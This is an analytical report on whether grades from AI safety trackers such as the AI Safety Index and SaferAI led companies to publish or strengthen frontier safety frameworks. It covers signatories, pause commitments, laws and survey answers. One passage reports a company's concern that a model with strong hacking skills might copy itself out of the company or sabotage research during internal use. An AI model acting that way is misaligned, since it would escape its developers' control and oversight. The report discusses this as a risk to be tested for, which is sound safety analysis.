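The only newcomer was Nvidia, which the tracker had never graded. It was missing from METR's list in March but had a framework by December. Of the three ungraded signatories without a framework after the deadline (Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.ai), only Nvidia later published one, and none of the six companies with an F did.

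That is the opposite of what one would expect if bad grades worked, but it is a single event. If one of these nine companies was certain to publish, and each was equally likely to be the one, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be an ungraded company. Nvidia may also have published because it saw its customers and competitors being graded and decided not to wait for its own grade. In that case grading did have an effect, but it would appear in this comparison as evidence against one.

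The Seoul text covers only frontier systems, so some of the six could argue that their promise no longer applies because they have stopped building such systems. For several of them, then, the failure to publish a framework may not show that they ignored their grades.

### Signing and publishing among nine companies

Two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) never signed the Seoul commitments, so the index allows a different comparison, between signatories and non-signatories. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

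| | Published a framework | Had not published |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Z.ai, Mistral |
| Did not sign | None | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |

Five of the seven signatories had published safety frameworks, and neither of the other two companies had. This is only weak evidence that the promise made a difference. If signing and publishing were unrelated, and five of the nine companies published anyway, there would be a one in six chance that both non-signatories were among the four that didn't publish. Most researchers would want a much lower probability before ruling out chance.

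Signing another voluntary text, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is linked to publishing a framework just as strongly. Four of the five companies that signed all or part of the Code had published one, compared with one of the four that didn't sign. Chance would also produce a split at least that lopsided one time in six. But the Code can't have caused the first versions of these frameworks, because it dates from July 2025 and all five companies that published one had released at least a draft by February of that year. A table this small can easily show a link where there was no effect.

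Among the nine companies, home country matches which ones published frameworks more closely than either text does. All five that published belong to American companies, and none of the other four is American. The pattern is looser among all twenty signatories, where nine of the eleven American companies have published, as have three of the nine others (Naver, Cohere and G42).

Signing the Seoul commitments made no visible difference among companies in China, the only country with both signatories and non-signatories. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai) has published a safety framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, have not published one either.

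Part of the reason may be that the Chinese companies have made a different promise at home. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. The wording often resembles the Seoul text, and both include adversarial testing and transparency. But the Chinese version has more on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul version is mainly about setting red lines and saying what happens when a model reaches them. A company can therefore keep the Chinese promise without publishing the kind of framework that the Seoul text calls for.

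Singer also reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and only Zhipu.ai signed. Companies chose whether to join, and those that already had a framework, or meant to write one, had less to lose by signing. Anthropic published its framework before there was anything to sign, and Magic had its framework before it joined.

The table can't show the effect of grades, because the Institute grades all nine companies. Z.ai and Mistral had both signed and received low grades but published no framework, so a signature and a low grade together are not enough to make a company publish one.

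### Z.ai and Mistral

Z.ai and Mistral are the hardest cases to reconcile with the view that grades lead companies to publish safety frameworks. Both had promised a framework by February 2025 and had low marks from more than one grader, but neither had published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

Z.ai has had the most warnings. It was in the first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and almost certainly got one of the tracker's six Fs. It then received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), a D in December 2025 and a D- in July 2026. The company answered the Institute's questionnaire for the latest edition, so being unaware of the index can't explain why it didn't publish a safety framework.

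Z.ai's overall grade rose from an F to a D in the second half of 2025, although the company still had no framework. The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that the company's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation. Reviewers also gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing general commitments, though one reviewer called those commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

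The index gives companies only a weak incentive to publish a safety framework. For safety frameworks alone, xAI, which has one, got a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, got a D-. That difference is about 0.3 points, which changes the overall score by only about 0.05 because the overall score is an average over six domains. xAI ranked below both companies overall.

The same arithmetic applies to Mistral, which came last with an overall score of 0.33 and an F for frameworks. Publishing a framework as good as xAI's would raise its score by about 0.17, to 0.50, which would still be an F, since xAI got an F with 0.65. A manager at Mistral who cared only about the overall letter grade would have no reason to publish one. The tracker gives a stronger incentive because it grades only the Seoul promise, but Mistral didn't respond to that either.

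Mistral has had fewer warnings than Z.ai. The index did not grade Mistral in December 2025. The July 2026 edition gave it an F, but came out a month after the evidence cutoff, so the grade couldn't have influenced what Mistral had done by then. The clearest public rebuke came from The Midas Project, which in February 2025 named Mistral among the companies that had fallen short. SaferAI had given Mistral a low rating even earlier.

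Mistral also signed the EU Code, which commits companies with the most capable models to have a safety framework before they put a model on the market. It may therefore have an internal document that it has chosen not to release. If so, publishing it would take almost no effort, but Mistral has not done so despite its Seoul promise and low grades.

One argument for excusing Mistral applies less well to Z.ai. The Institute includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European one, so its presence in the index isn't strong evidence that its models are at the frontier. Z.ai doesn't need a regional place, because Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are also Asian.

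The more plausible explanation for Z.ai is that the grades' audience is outside China. The Institute noted in 2025 that public self-governance is much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. Chinese rules require security assessments before a public release, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators make frontier safety policies compulsory. Z.ai therefore has little to fear in China from an American grade on a document its government doesn't require. MiniMax and 01.ai, which none of the three graders had covered, behaved the same way, so the extra attention to Z.ai made no visible difference.

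These two cases show that low grades can fail repeatedly, but not that they always fail. A company with American staff, customers and investors, such as xAI, might be more sensitive to grades.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI had low grades, then published a draft, missed its own date for the final version, drew public criticism for missing it and published the final version afterwards. No other signatory's history looks so much like a response to outside pressure.

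xAI's draft safety policy of February 2025 was eight pages long, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, and the Midas Project, a watchdog, pointed this out. Wiggers (2025) reported the lapse for TechCrunch on 13 May in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* and credited the Midas Project with noticing it. Çelebi (2025) repeated the story the next day in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Both Wiggers and Çelebi place the February summit in Seoul, but it took place in Paris.

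The final framework carries the date 20 August 2025. That is 102 days after xAI's own deadline and 99 days after Wiggers' report.

The order of events therefore means the Midas Project could have had some influence, but xAI also faced other criticism during those 99 days. In July it released Grok 4, its newest model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had not published a system card, the report on a model's risks and tests that other leading developers normally publish. The July edition of the AI Safety Index also appeared, although its reviewers had finished scoring before Grok 4 was released. Anyone who credits the watchdog's May notice has to explain why the July criticism, which came closer to the result, mattered less.

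EU rules are a stronger rival explanation because they fit the timing of xAI's framework better than a news story from mid-May does. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, and the legal obligations that the Code helps companies meet took effect in August. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which calls for a framework. It finished its framework in August.

The Code is a less complete explanation of why xAI made the document public, since a company can sign it without publishing a framework, as Mistral did. But xAI had already published a draft and said that a final version would follow, so releasing that version was the natural next step, and withholding it would have invited the same criticism again. The Seoul promise, the draft and the expectation of further criticism could all have contributed to xAI's decision to publish.

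In May, the Midas Project criticised xAI for not having a final version. Any finished document would have corrected that, so the final version is little evidence of whose complaint xAI was answering. The Midas Project had also criticised vague thresholds across the industry in February, and xAI's framework does quantify some catastrophic events in deaths and economic damage. Even so, xAI evidently didn't work through its critics' complaints one by one. In July 2026, the Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority, which in their view left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

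Mistral is the closest comparison to xAI. The Midas Project named both companies in February 2025, both signed at least the safety part of the EU Code, and neither had a final framework in May. Only xAI went on to publish one. The main difference is that xAI had a draft and had set its own deadline, which gave journalists something specific to report. If The Midas Project had an effect, it probably came from holding xAI to that deadline rather than from the letter grade, since Mistral also received a grade and did nothing about it.

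Nvidia published its first framework between March and December 2025, although the tracker had not graded the company and there were no news reports of it missing a deadline. Companies could evidently have other reasons to publish in 2025, which complicates the comparison.

Neither METR's account of xAI's framework nor the Institute's summary of it explains why the company published it when it did, so the case that grades led to its publication rests on timing.

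The Midas Project made the lapse public and may have brought the final version forward by some weeks. xAI would probably have finished the draft anyway, because it had promised a final version and was about to come under European rules that called for one. Dated working copies would help show how much the publicity mattered. If xAI's staff resumed work on the draft in the days after 13 May, the Midas Project deserves much of the credit, but if they left it alone until the EU published its Code in July, the group deserves very little.

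## Did low grades lead companies to strengthen their frameworks?

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, low grades mostly did not lead them to strengthen their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all revised their safety frameworks since the graders started work, and some of the new versions cover more risks. But the companies left most of the faults that graders had named unfixed and weakened some of their promises. New laws explain the improvements at least as well as low grades do.

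### Scores in the AI Safety Index

In the first edition of the AI Safety Index, in December 2024, seven reviewers graded six companies on 42 indicators. The highest grade was a C and Meta got an F, according to headlines that the Future of Life Institute lists beside the results. The Institute cut the indicators to 33 for the second edition, so the table starts with that edition. The last column gives the grades for safety frameworks alone, in the same order as the editions. A news search found no edition later than July 2026.

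| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C, C+, B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C, C+, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D+, C+, C |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+, D+, D |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+, D+, C- |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F, D-, D- |
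| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F, F, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | –, F, D- |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | –, –, F |

Seven companies have scores from both July 2025 and July 2026. Their average rose by 0.07, from 1.40 to 1.47, on a scale that runs to 4.3. Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai each gained about a quarter of a point, OpenAI gained 0.18, DeepSeek 0.10 and Anthropic 0.02, while xAI lost 0.58. Without xAI, the average gain would be 0.18.

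The four companies that scored lowest in July 2025 gained 0.01 on average, while the top three gained 0.15. If low grades made companies improve, the lowest scorers should have gained the most, as the poorly rated firms did in Chatterji and Toffel's study. But with so few companies, the result depends on xAI, whose score fell. The other three low scorers gained 0.21 on average, more than the top three.

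xAI's fall had little to do with its framework. Its framework grade went from D+ to D, which costs about 0.05 overall. It lost far more in governance (C- to F), information sharing (C+ to D) and current harms (D+ to F). xAI finished its framework during that year, and its overall score nearly halved anyway.

Meta's better framework grade also accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.22 that the company's score gained between December 2025 and July 2026. Meta's largest gain was in information sharing, where one of the ten indicators is whether a company answers the Institute's own questionnaire.

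Regression to the mean doesn't explain much here. Scores from July 2025 and July 2026 correlate at about 0.94, so a company with Meta's first score would be expected to gain only about 0.02 from it.

### Why small changes in the index mean little

The average for the seven companies rose by 0.24 in the second half of 2025 and then fell by 0.17. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved.

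Much of this movement may have nothing to do with frameworks. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months and was back down to 0.47 seven months later, though the company published no framework in that time. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek for contributing to technical standards and for having employees who had become more outspoken about risk. Reviewers also commended practices that Chinese law requires. Those may be good reasons for a higher grade, but most would still have applied the following July, when the score had fallen.

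The review panel also changed, from six people in July 2025 to eight in December and seven in July 2026, and only four people served on all three panels. The Institute lets reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and not every reviewer grades every domain. Replacing one of seven reviewers with someone who grades half a grade point higher across the board would raise every company's score by about 0.07, which is the entire average gain.

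In 2026 the Future of Life Institute also added two indicators to its current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer pointed to a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The finding may be a good reason to lower Meta's grade, but we can't tell from it whether Meta was managing severe risks better or worse than before.

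Letter grades exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in the Institute's table because its score fell by 0.03. The accompanying text still lists its grade as a C+.

The framework grades bear more directly on the question, and they rose by more. The seven companies gained an average of 0.36 grade points over the year, but the scoring process also changed. SaferAI carried out the analysis for the July 2025 edition, as the Future of Life Institute explained at the time. By July 2026, SaferAI supplied only the indicators and evidence, and the Institute's reviewers did all the scoring. Anthropic and OpenAI each rose from a C to a C+ in the second half of 2025 without issuing new versions of their frameworks, so at least part of the average gain came from changes in grading.

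### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. SaferAI's researchers wrote in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that they hoped the ratings would give companies an incentive to manage risks better. No company scored above 4, the range SaferAI considered strong.

In the second round, in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than before. DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in the first round but now scored below it, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

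SaferAI changed its method between the rounds, which probably explains much of both declines. At first it counted everything the companies had published, including research papers and the system cards that accompany new models. From 2025 it counted only the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's report on its December scoring, gives two reasons. A research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework is a commitment to keep doing it. SaferAI also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot.

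In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. Its framework didn't commit the company to that practice, so the research no longer counted. Google DeepMind was vulnerable for the same reason. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

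SaferAI also added governance, which now makes up a quarter of the score. This hurt DeepMind, whose 11% for governance is its worst result, and helped Anthropic, whose 49% is its best. On the December 2025 figures, DeepMind and Meta would be level at 23% if governance didn't count. So adding governance can explain Meta's small lead, but not why DeepMind lost its two-to-one advantage. The narrower scope must also have mattered, and so must Meta's first framework, published in February 2025.

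None of this means that Anthropic's or DeepMind's framework got worse between the first two rounds. Judging whether a framework got worse requires two rounds that use the same method, and SaferAI has kept its method fixed since July 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | New framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | No |
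| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Yes |

No company raised its score, not even the two that issued new frameworks. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point without changing their frameworks, presumably because SaferAI rechecked its scores for consistency, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. However, five months is a short time for a large company to rewrite a policy, and SaferAI updated its analysis again in July 2026.

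Companies with low scores had room to improve. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria, compared with a median of 18% for the twelve frameworks. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could imitate the risk committees and internal audits that other industries have long had. A company that cared about its score could gain some of those points with little effort.

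### Did the new versions fix the named faults?

A company can fix one fault in its framework and introduce another without changing its score, so it helps to look at what changed in the text.

In July 2025, SaferAI criticized Google DeepMind for making few firm commitments. By December, DeepMind had issued a third version of its framework, which was less firm than the second. In the second version, DeepMind said it would update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to use, as it learned from testing and revised its understanding of the threats. In the third, it says it will update them only "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

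The second version of DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave the example of doubling the rate seen in 2020–2024. The third version refers to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates" and gives no number. DeepMind also replaced the names of the three internal councils responsible for the framework with "appropriate governance function". A company trying to please SaferAI would at least have kept the names, since that required no effort.

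DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the new version of its framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four of the risk areas they look for. The additions and losses seem to have cancelled out in SaferAI's score. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, however, raised DeepMind's framework grade from D+ to C+. In July 2026 they lowered it to a C and asked for clear decision-making authority and measurable thresholds, which the Institute had already recommended in December.

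In October 2024, SaferAI named three faults in the frameworks of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the companies stated a risk tolerance (the most risk it would accept), estimated risks in numbers, even roughly, or had a systematic process for identifying risks. OpenAI had its second framework in place by July 2025.

OpenAI made some progress on the last of these. The second version of its framework gives criteria for deciding which risks to track, such as being plausible, measurable and severe. By December 2025 it had SaferAI's highest score for risk identification, at 32%. But it had dropped its earlier framework's workstream for finding new kinds of risk, and no company scored above 10% for that. The other two faults remained across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

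Meta offers better evidence that low grades led to stronger frameworks. In December 2025 the Institute wrote that Meta's trigger for taking precautions was too high and that it was unclear who made the decisions. It also advised the company to take frontier risks more seriously. By June 2026 Meta had expanded its framework, adding more detail on threats and new provisions on loss of control, the danger that a model acts outside human direction. Its framework grade rose from D+ to C-.

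The new provisions on loss of control fit the Institute's advice, but that advice was so general that many other changes would have fit it too. Meta improved most in threat modelling, which was already its strength. SaferAI had given it 41% there, the highest score of the twelve. The more specific complaint about decisions still applied in July 2026, when the reviewers found that the board had no power over deployment. They also complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds.

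xAI had the plainest advice of all. In July 2025 the Institute told it to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The final version appeared about a month later. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had also removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4's results were the reason.

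Advice and action matched more closely on whistleblowing. In July 2025 the Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December Anthropic had promised to do so soon, and by July 2026 it had, but the other three had not. The request was specific and easy to meet, so one would expect a grader to be able to bring about this kind of change. OpenAI had published its policy only after media reports revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

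SaferAI also influenced one framework directly. It discloses in its report that it helped G42, an Emirati company, with the process of writing the company's framework. G42 came third of the twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Meta and DeepMind, and scored 90% for both its risk committee and its commitment to external audits. SaferAI's help is a reason to treat G42's score with some caution. It also suggests that graders can shape a framework when a company wants their advice, but it isn't evidence that low grades have this effect, because G42 had no low grade to respond to.

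Direct evidence of why companies changed their frameworks is missing. A search of the graders' reports and METR's comparison of frameworks found no company that credited a grader for a change, in a changelog or anywhere else, though the graders would have had good reason to mention it. Stelling and colleagues complain that without changelogs, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from a weaker commitment. The lack of changelogs also means outsiders can't tell whether a company was responding to criticism.

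### Laws as a rival explanation

Companies received these grades while governments were starting to regulate the frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and to cover models they use only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Fortune (2025) described it as the first law to require safety disclosures from frontier AI companies.

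Other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois has SB 315. The table lists the revisions alongside the grades and laws.

| Date | Revision | Most recent grades | Nearest legal event |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2025 | OpenAI, second version | SaferAI, October 2024; Index, December 2024 | EU Code published, July 2025 |
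| 20 August 2025 | xAI, final version | Index and SaferAI, July 2025 | EU obligations began, August 2025 |
| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Index and SaferAI, July 2025 | SB 53 passed, autumn 2025 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, separate compliance framework | Index, December 2025 | SB 53 passed, autumn 2025 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, third version | Index and SaferAI, December 2025 | SB 53 passed, autumn 2025 |
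| By June 2026 | Meta, revised version | Index and SaferAI, December 2025 | RAISE Act due, January 2027 |

Every revision came after a grade and within about a year of a legal event, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of grades from the effect of the law. The wording of the revisions doesn't help much either, because a change that satisfied a grader would often satisfy a regulator too. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU Code, and in 2026 the Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant state laws along with the evidence.

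There are still reasons to give the laws more of the credit than the grades. In its July 2026 edition, the Institute wrote that companies had published and updated fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". The Institute grades companies to improve their behaviour, so it would presumably prefer to say that its grades had worked. Its president, Max Tegmark, had similarly told Fortune in December 2025 that competition trumped safety because of a lack of regulation.

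Anthropic, too, seems to have written a new document to comply with a law. In December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, and both the name and the date suggest this purpose. It also kept its existing policy, which SaferAI considered more comprehensive.

The three Chinese companies in the index were also graded but were less exposed to these laws. By June 2026 they still had no frameworks, while all five American companies had updated theirs. If grades were the main cause, one would expect at least some progress toward frameworks among the Chinese companies, though they differ from the American ones in many other ways.

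A law can also make a framework weaker. If a company risks a fine for breaking its own rules, its lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". SaferAI marks companies down for such wording, so the law would then encourage language that the grades penalize. This might explain some of the vaguer language in the recent versions, but it can't explain all of it. xAI made its changes before SB 53 passed, and a $1 million fine is small for companies of this size.

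Independent audits will provide a useful test of the grades' influence. The Institute's experts called for outside checks on framework compliance in the first edition of the index, in December 2024. In July 2026 its reviewers still found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. If all the leading companies now hire one, they will have done so within weeks of the government's demand, after two years of requests from the graders.

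### The retreat from pausing

The leading companies weakened their most demanding promise, the commitment to pause, while the graders were asking for firmer promises. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors don't pause.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause development from the third version of its policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By mid-2026, Anthropic had been graded in three rounds of SaferAI's ratings and four editions of the index, three of which came out before the change.

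Anthropic had already given the reasoning behind such exceptions in the previous version of its framework, where it wrote that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small", so it might lower its own requirements. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has made the related argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others take fewer precautions. If the most cautious developer stops and the others don't, the same dangerous models may still be built, and the people most worried about them may have less influence.

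Other companies use similar reasoning. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. In the version SaferAI assessed, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add beyond that from competitors' models. The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

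The baseline rises each time a company releases a riskier model. If each company lets itself release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, five such releases could raise the risk by as much as 61% without any company breaking its own rule. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear a collective weakening of this kind.

The Institute's reviewers had the same worry in July 2026. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backtracked. The Institute advised Anthropic and DeepMind to reverse course.

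Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading companies stopping too, under terms that everyone could verify. That is consistent with their objection to pausing alone, but the promise differs from the one in the Seoul text, which each company could keep by itself.

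Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic explained its decision publicly and at length, as the Seoul text requires. Close attention from graders may have encouraged this openness, but DeepMind had the same graders and did not clearly justify its own revisions.

The grades gave companies little reason to avoid weakening their frameworks. Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition that criticised its retreat, and that B- is the highest framework grade in any of the last three editions. Meta's grade also rose. Anthropic's higher grade may have been fair, because the reviewers were judging whole documents and credited the company with detailed definitions and external reviews of its risk reports. But a manager who looked only at the letter grade would have concluded that dropping the pause commitment carried no penalty. The companies might still have retreated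 sooner, or further, if nobody had been grading them.

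## How do companies respond to the graders themselves?

Companies have been more willing to answer graders' questions than to fix the faults graders find. Of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, two answered that index's survey and five answered the latest one. Some of their answers contain facts they had not published elsewhere. But cooperation varies by grader. The share of companies that agreed to report to an older Stanford University scorecard fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

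### Who answers the survey

Before each edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire on matters they rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblower protection. It passes the answers to its reviewers and later publishes them. According to the Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), xAI and Z.ai answered the first survey, OpenAI declined to support the project, and the other three companies only pointed to material they had already published. The Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists three responses for July 2025.

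| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Public sources only | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
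| Mistral | – | – | – | No |
| Total | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Participation has levelled off. In July 2026, Meta answered for the first time, but xAI, which had always answered before, did not. The three companies that the Institute added after the first edition have never answered.

Five leading companies took part in the December 2025 edition, more than in any earlier one, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. In the press release, Cumming wrote that five had taken part "for the first time", which makes the growth look more sudden than it was.

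A shorter questionnaire may have helped persuade companies to take part. The Institute cut the number of questions from 85 in its first survey to 33 in its second, but only OpenAI joined then. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined later. The survey had 34 questions by July 2026, so its length can't explain why those three changed their minds.

Meta's decision to complete the survey looks more like a response to the Institute. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete it, and only Meta did in the next edition. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, had reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that didn't respond. Being the only American holdout may have influenced Meta more than the advice did, since the advice had no visible effect on the two Chinese companies.

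A "yes" in the table can also mean very little. In 2024 the Institute did not count Anthropic as having answered, because the company only pointed to public documents. Anthropic's 2026 response counts, although its answer on emergency planning only links to such documents. Z.ai and Google DeepMind both skipped the section on whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind said nothing had changed since the year before.

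Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that the number of companies taking part "shows that they care". More than half of them did take part. But the claim about internal discussions comes from the head of the organisation that issues the grades, and Axios' story doesn't name a company or a decision that the survey affected. The companies that took part must have had some discussion to write and approve their answers, but Tegmark's claim doesn't establish whether it went further.

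### What the answers revealed

The most useful answers to the graders don't flatter the company. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the summary in the model card, the document describing the model and its tests, had not mentioned this. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the summary could not have known that the tested and released versions differed.

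OpenAI disclosed in its survey answers that outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, only after many of its own teams had access to the model for normal use. Elsewhere in the survey, OpenAI explained why the order matters. A model with strong hacking skills could plausibly succeed if it were inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research there. Testing before public release does not address that danger if the model is already in wide use inside the company. In the same edition, the Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

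Z.ai answered that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release.

A new question in 2026 was about how independent the outside testers were. OpenAI listed six organisations as having no governance ties to it, but only three of them as having no financial ties: METR and the American and British government institutes. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers, but that the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. Firms in other industries usually pay their auditors too, so payment doesn't make a test worthless, but a reader who sees "external testing" in a model card would want to know about the payment.

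The Institute can't verify these answers and says it has to assume they are truthful. This matters most for claims that make a company look good. Z.ai has published no safety framework, yet it ticked every item on a list of emergency measures, including a live drill within the past year and a 24-hour duty roster. It may have all of these measures in place. In the first survey, Z.ai reported watermarking AI-generated content, but the Institute couldn't find the practice documented on the company's website.

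The Institute has also mishandled some of the survey answers. An answer about changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under both Google DeepMind's name and OpenAI's, apparently by mistake. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet for reviewers listed implementation as still in progress. Anyone who cites a single answer should check it against the company's other documents.

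### Who got the whistleblowing policies published?

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them from retaliation. If the policy is public, outsiders can check it for hidden restrictions.

The index deserves little credit for OpenAI's policy, the first that any of the graded companies published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the policy followed press reports on non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising the company. The dispute led to a "Right to Warn" campaign for stronger whistleblower rights in June 2024. The Institute links to a copy of the policy with October 2024 in its file name, two months before the first index came out. OpenAI then refused to take part in that index, so it is unlikely that it published the policy to please the Institute.

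The campaign's effect is harder to separate from that of the press reports, because both were part of the same dispute. The reports probably mattered more, since they revealed the clauses.

The index more plausibly influenced Anthropic. The company renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, before the first edition of the index came out. But it published a policy only after the Institute had advised it to, and it described the policy in the survey before publishing it.

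Between the advice and the publication, Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice, which lists publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. In September 2025 it also endorsed California's SB 53, which bans retaliation and requires an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. Google DeepMind and Mistral also signed the Code, but neither has published a policy, so the Institute's request is still a plausible part of why Anthropic published its policy.

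Anthropic also published less than the full whistleblowing policy the Institute had asked for. The public document covers breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, and the company told the Institute that a broader policy, on violations of law and company rules, remains internal.

Google DeepMind answered the Institute's questions about its whistleblowing policy but didn't publish the policy. Tegmark nevertheless told Kulp that Google's openness about whistleblowing was an example of how companies had improved. He had a point, because the Institute publishes the answers, but outsiders can't check them against the policy itself.

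The scoring rewards this kind of disclosure generously. The Institute rates whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gives no points where it has no information. Google DeepMind averaged 5.6, and the survey was the only evidence listed. OpenAI, which publishes its policy, averaged 5.4. On this indicator, a company can therefore score slightly higher by describing a private policy than by publishing one.

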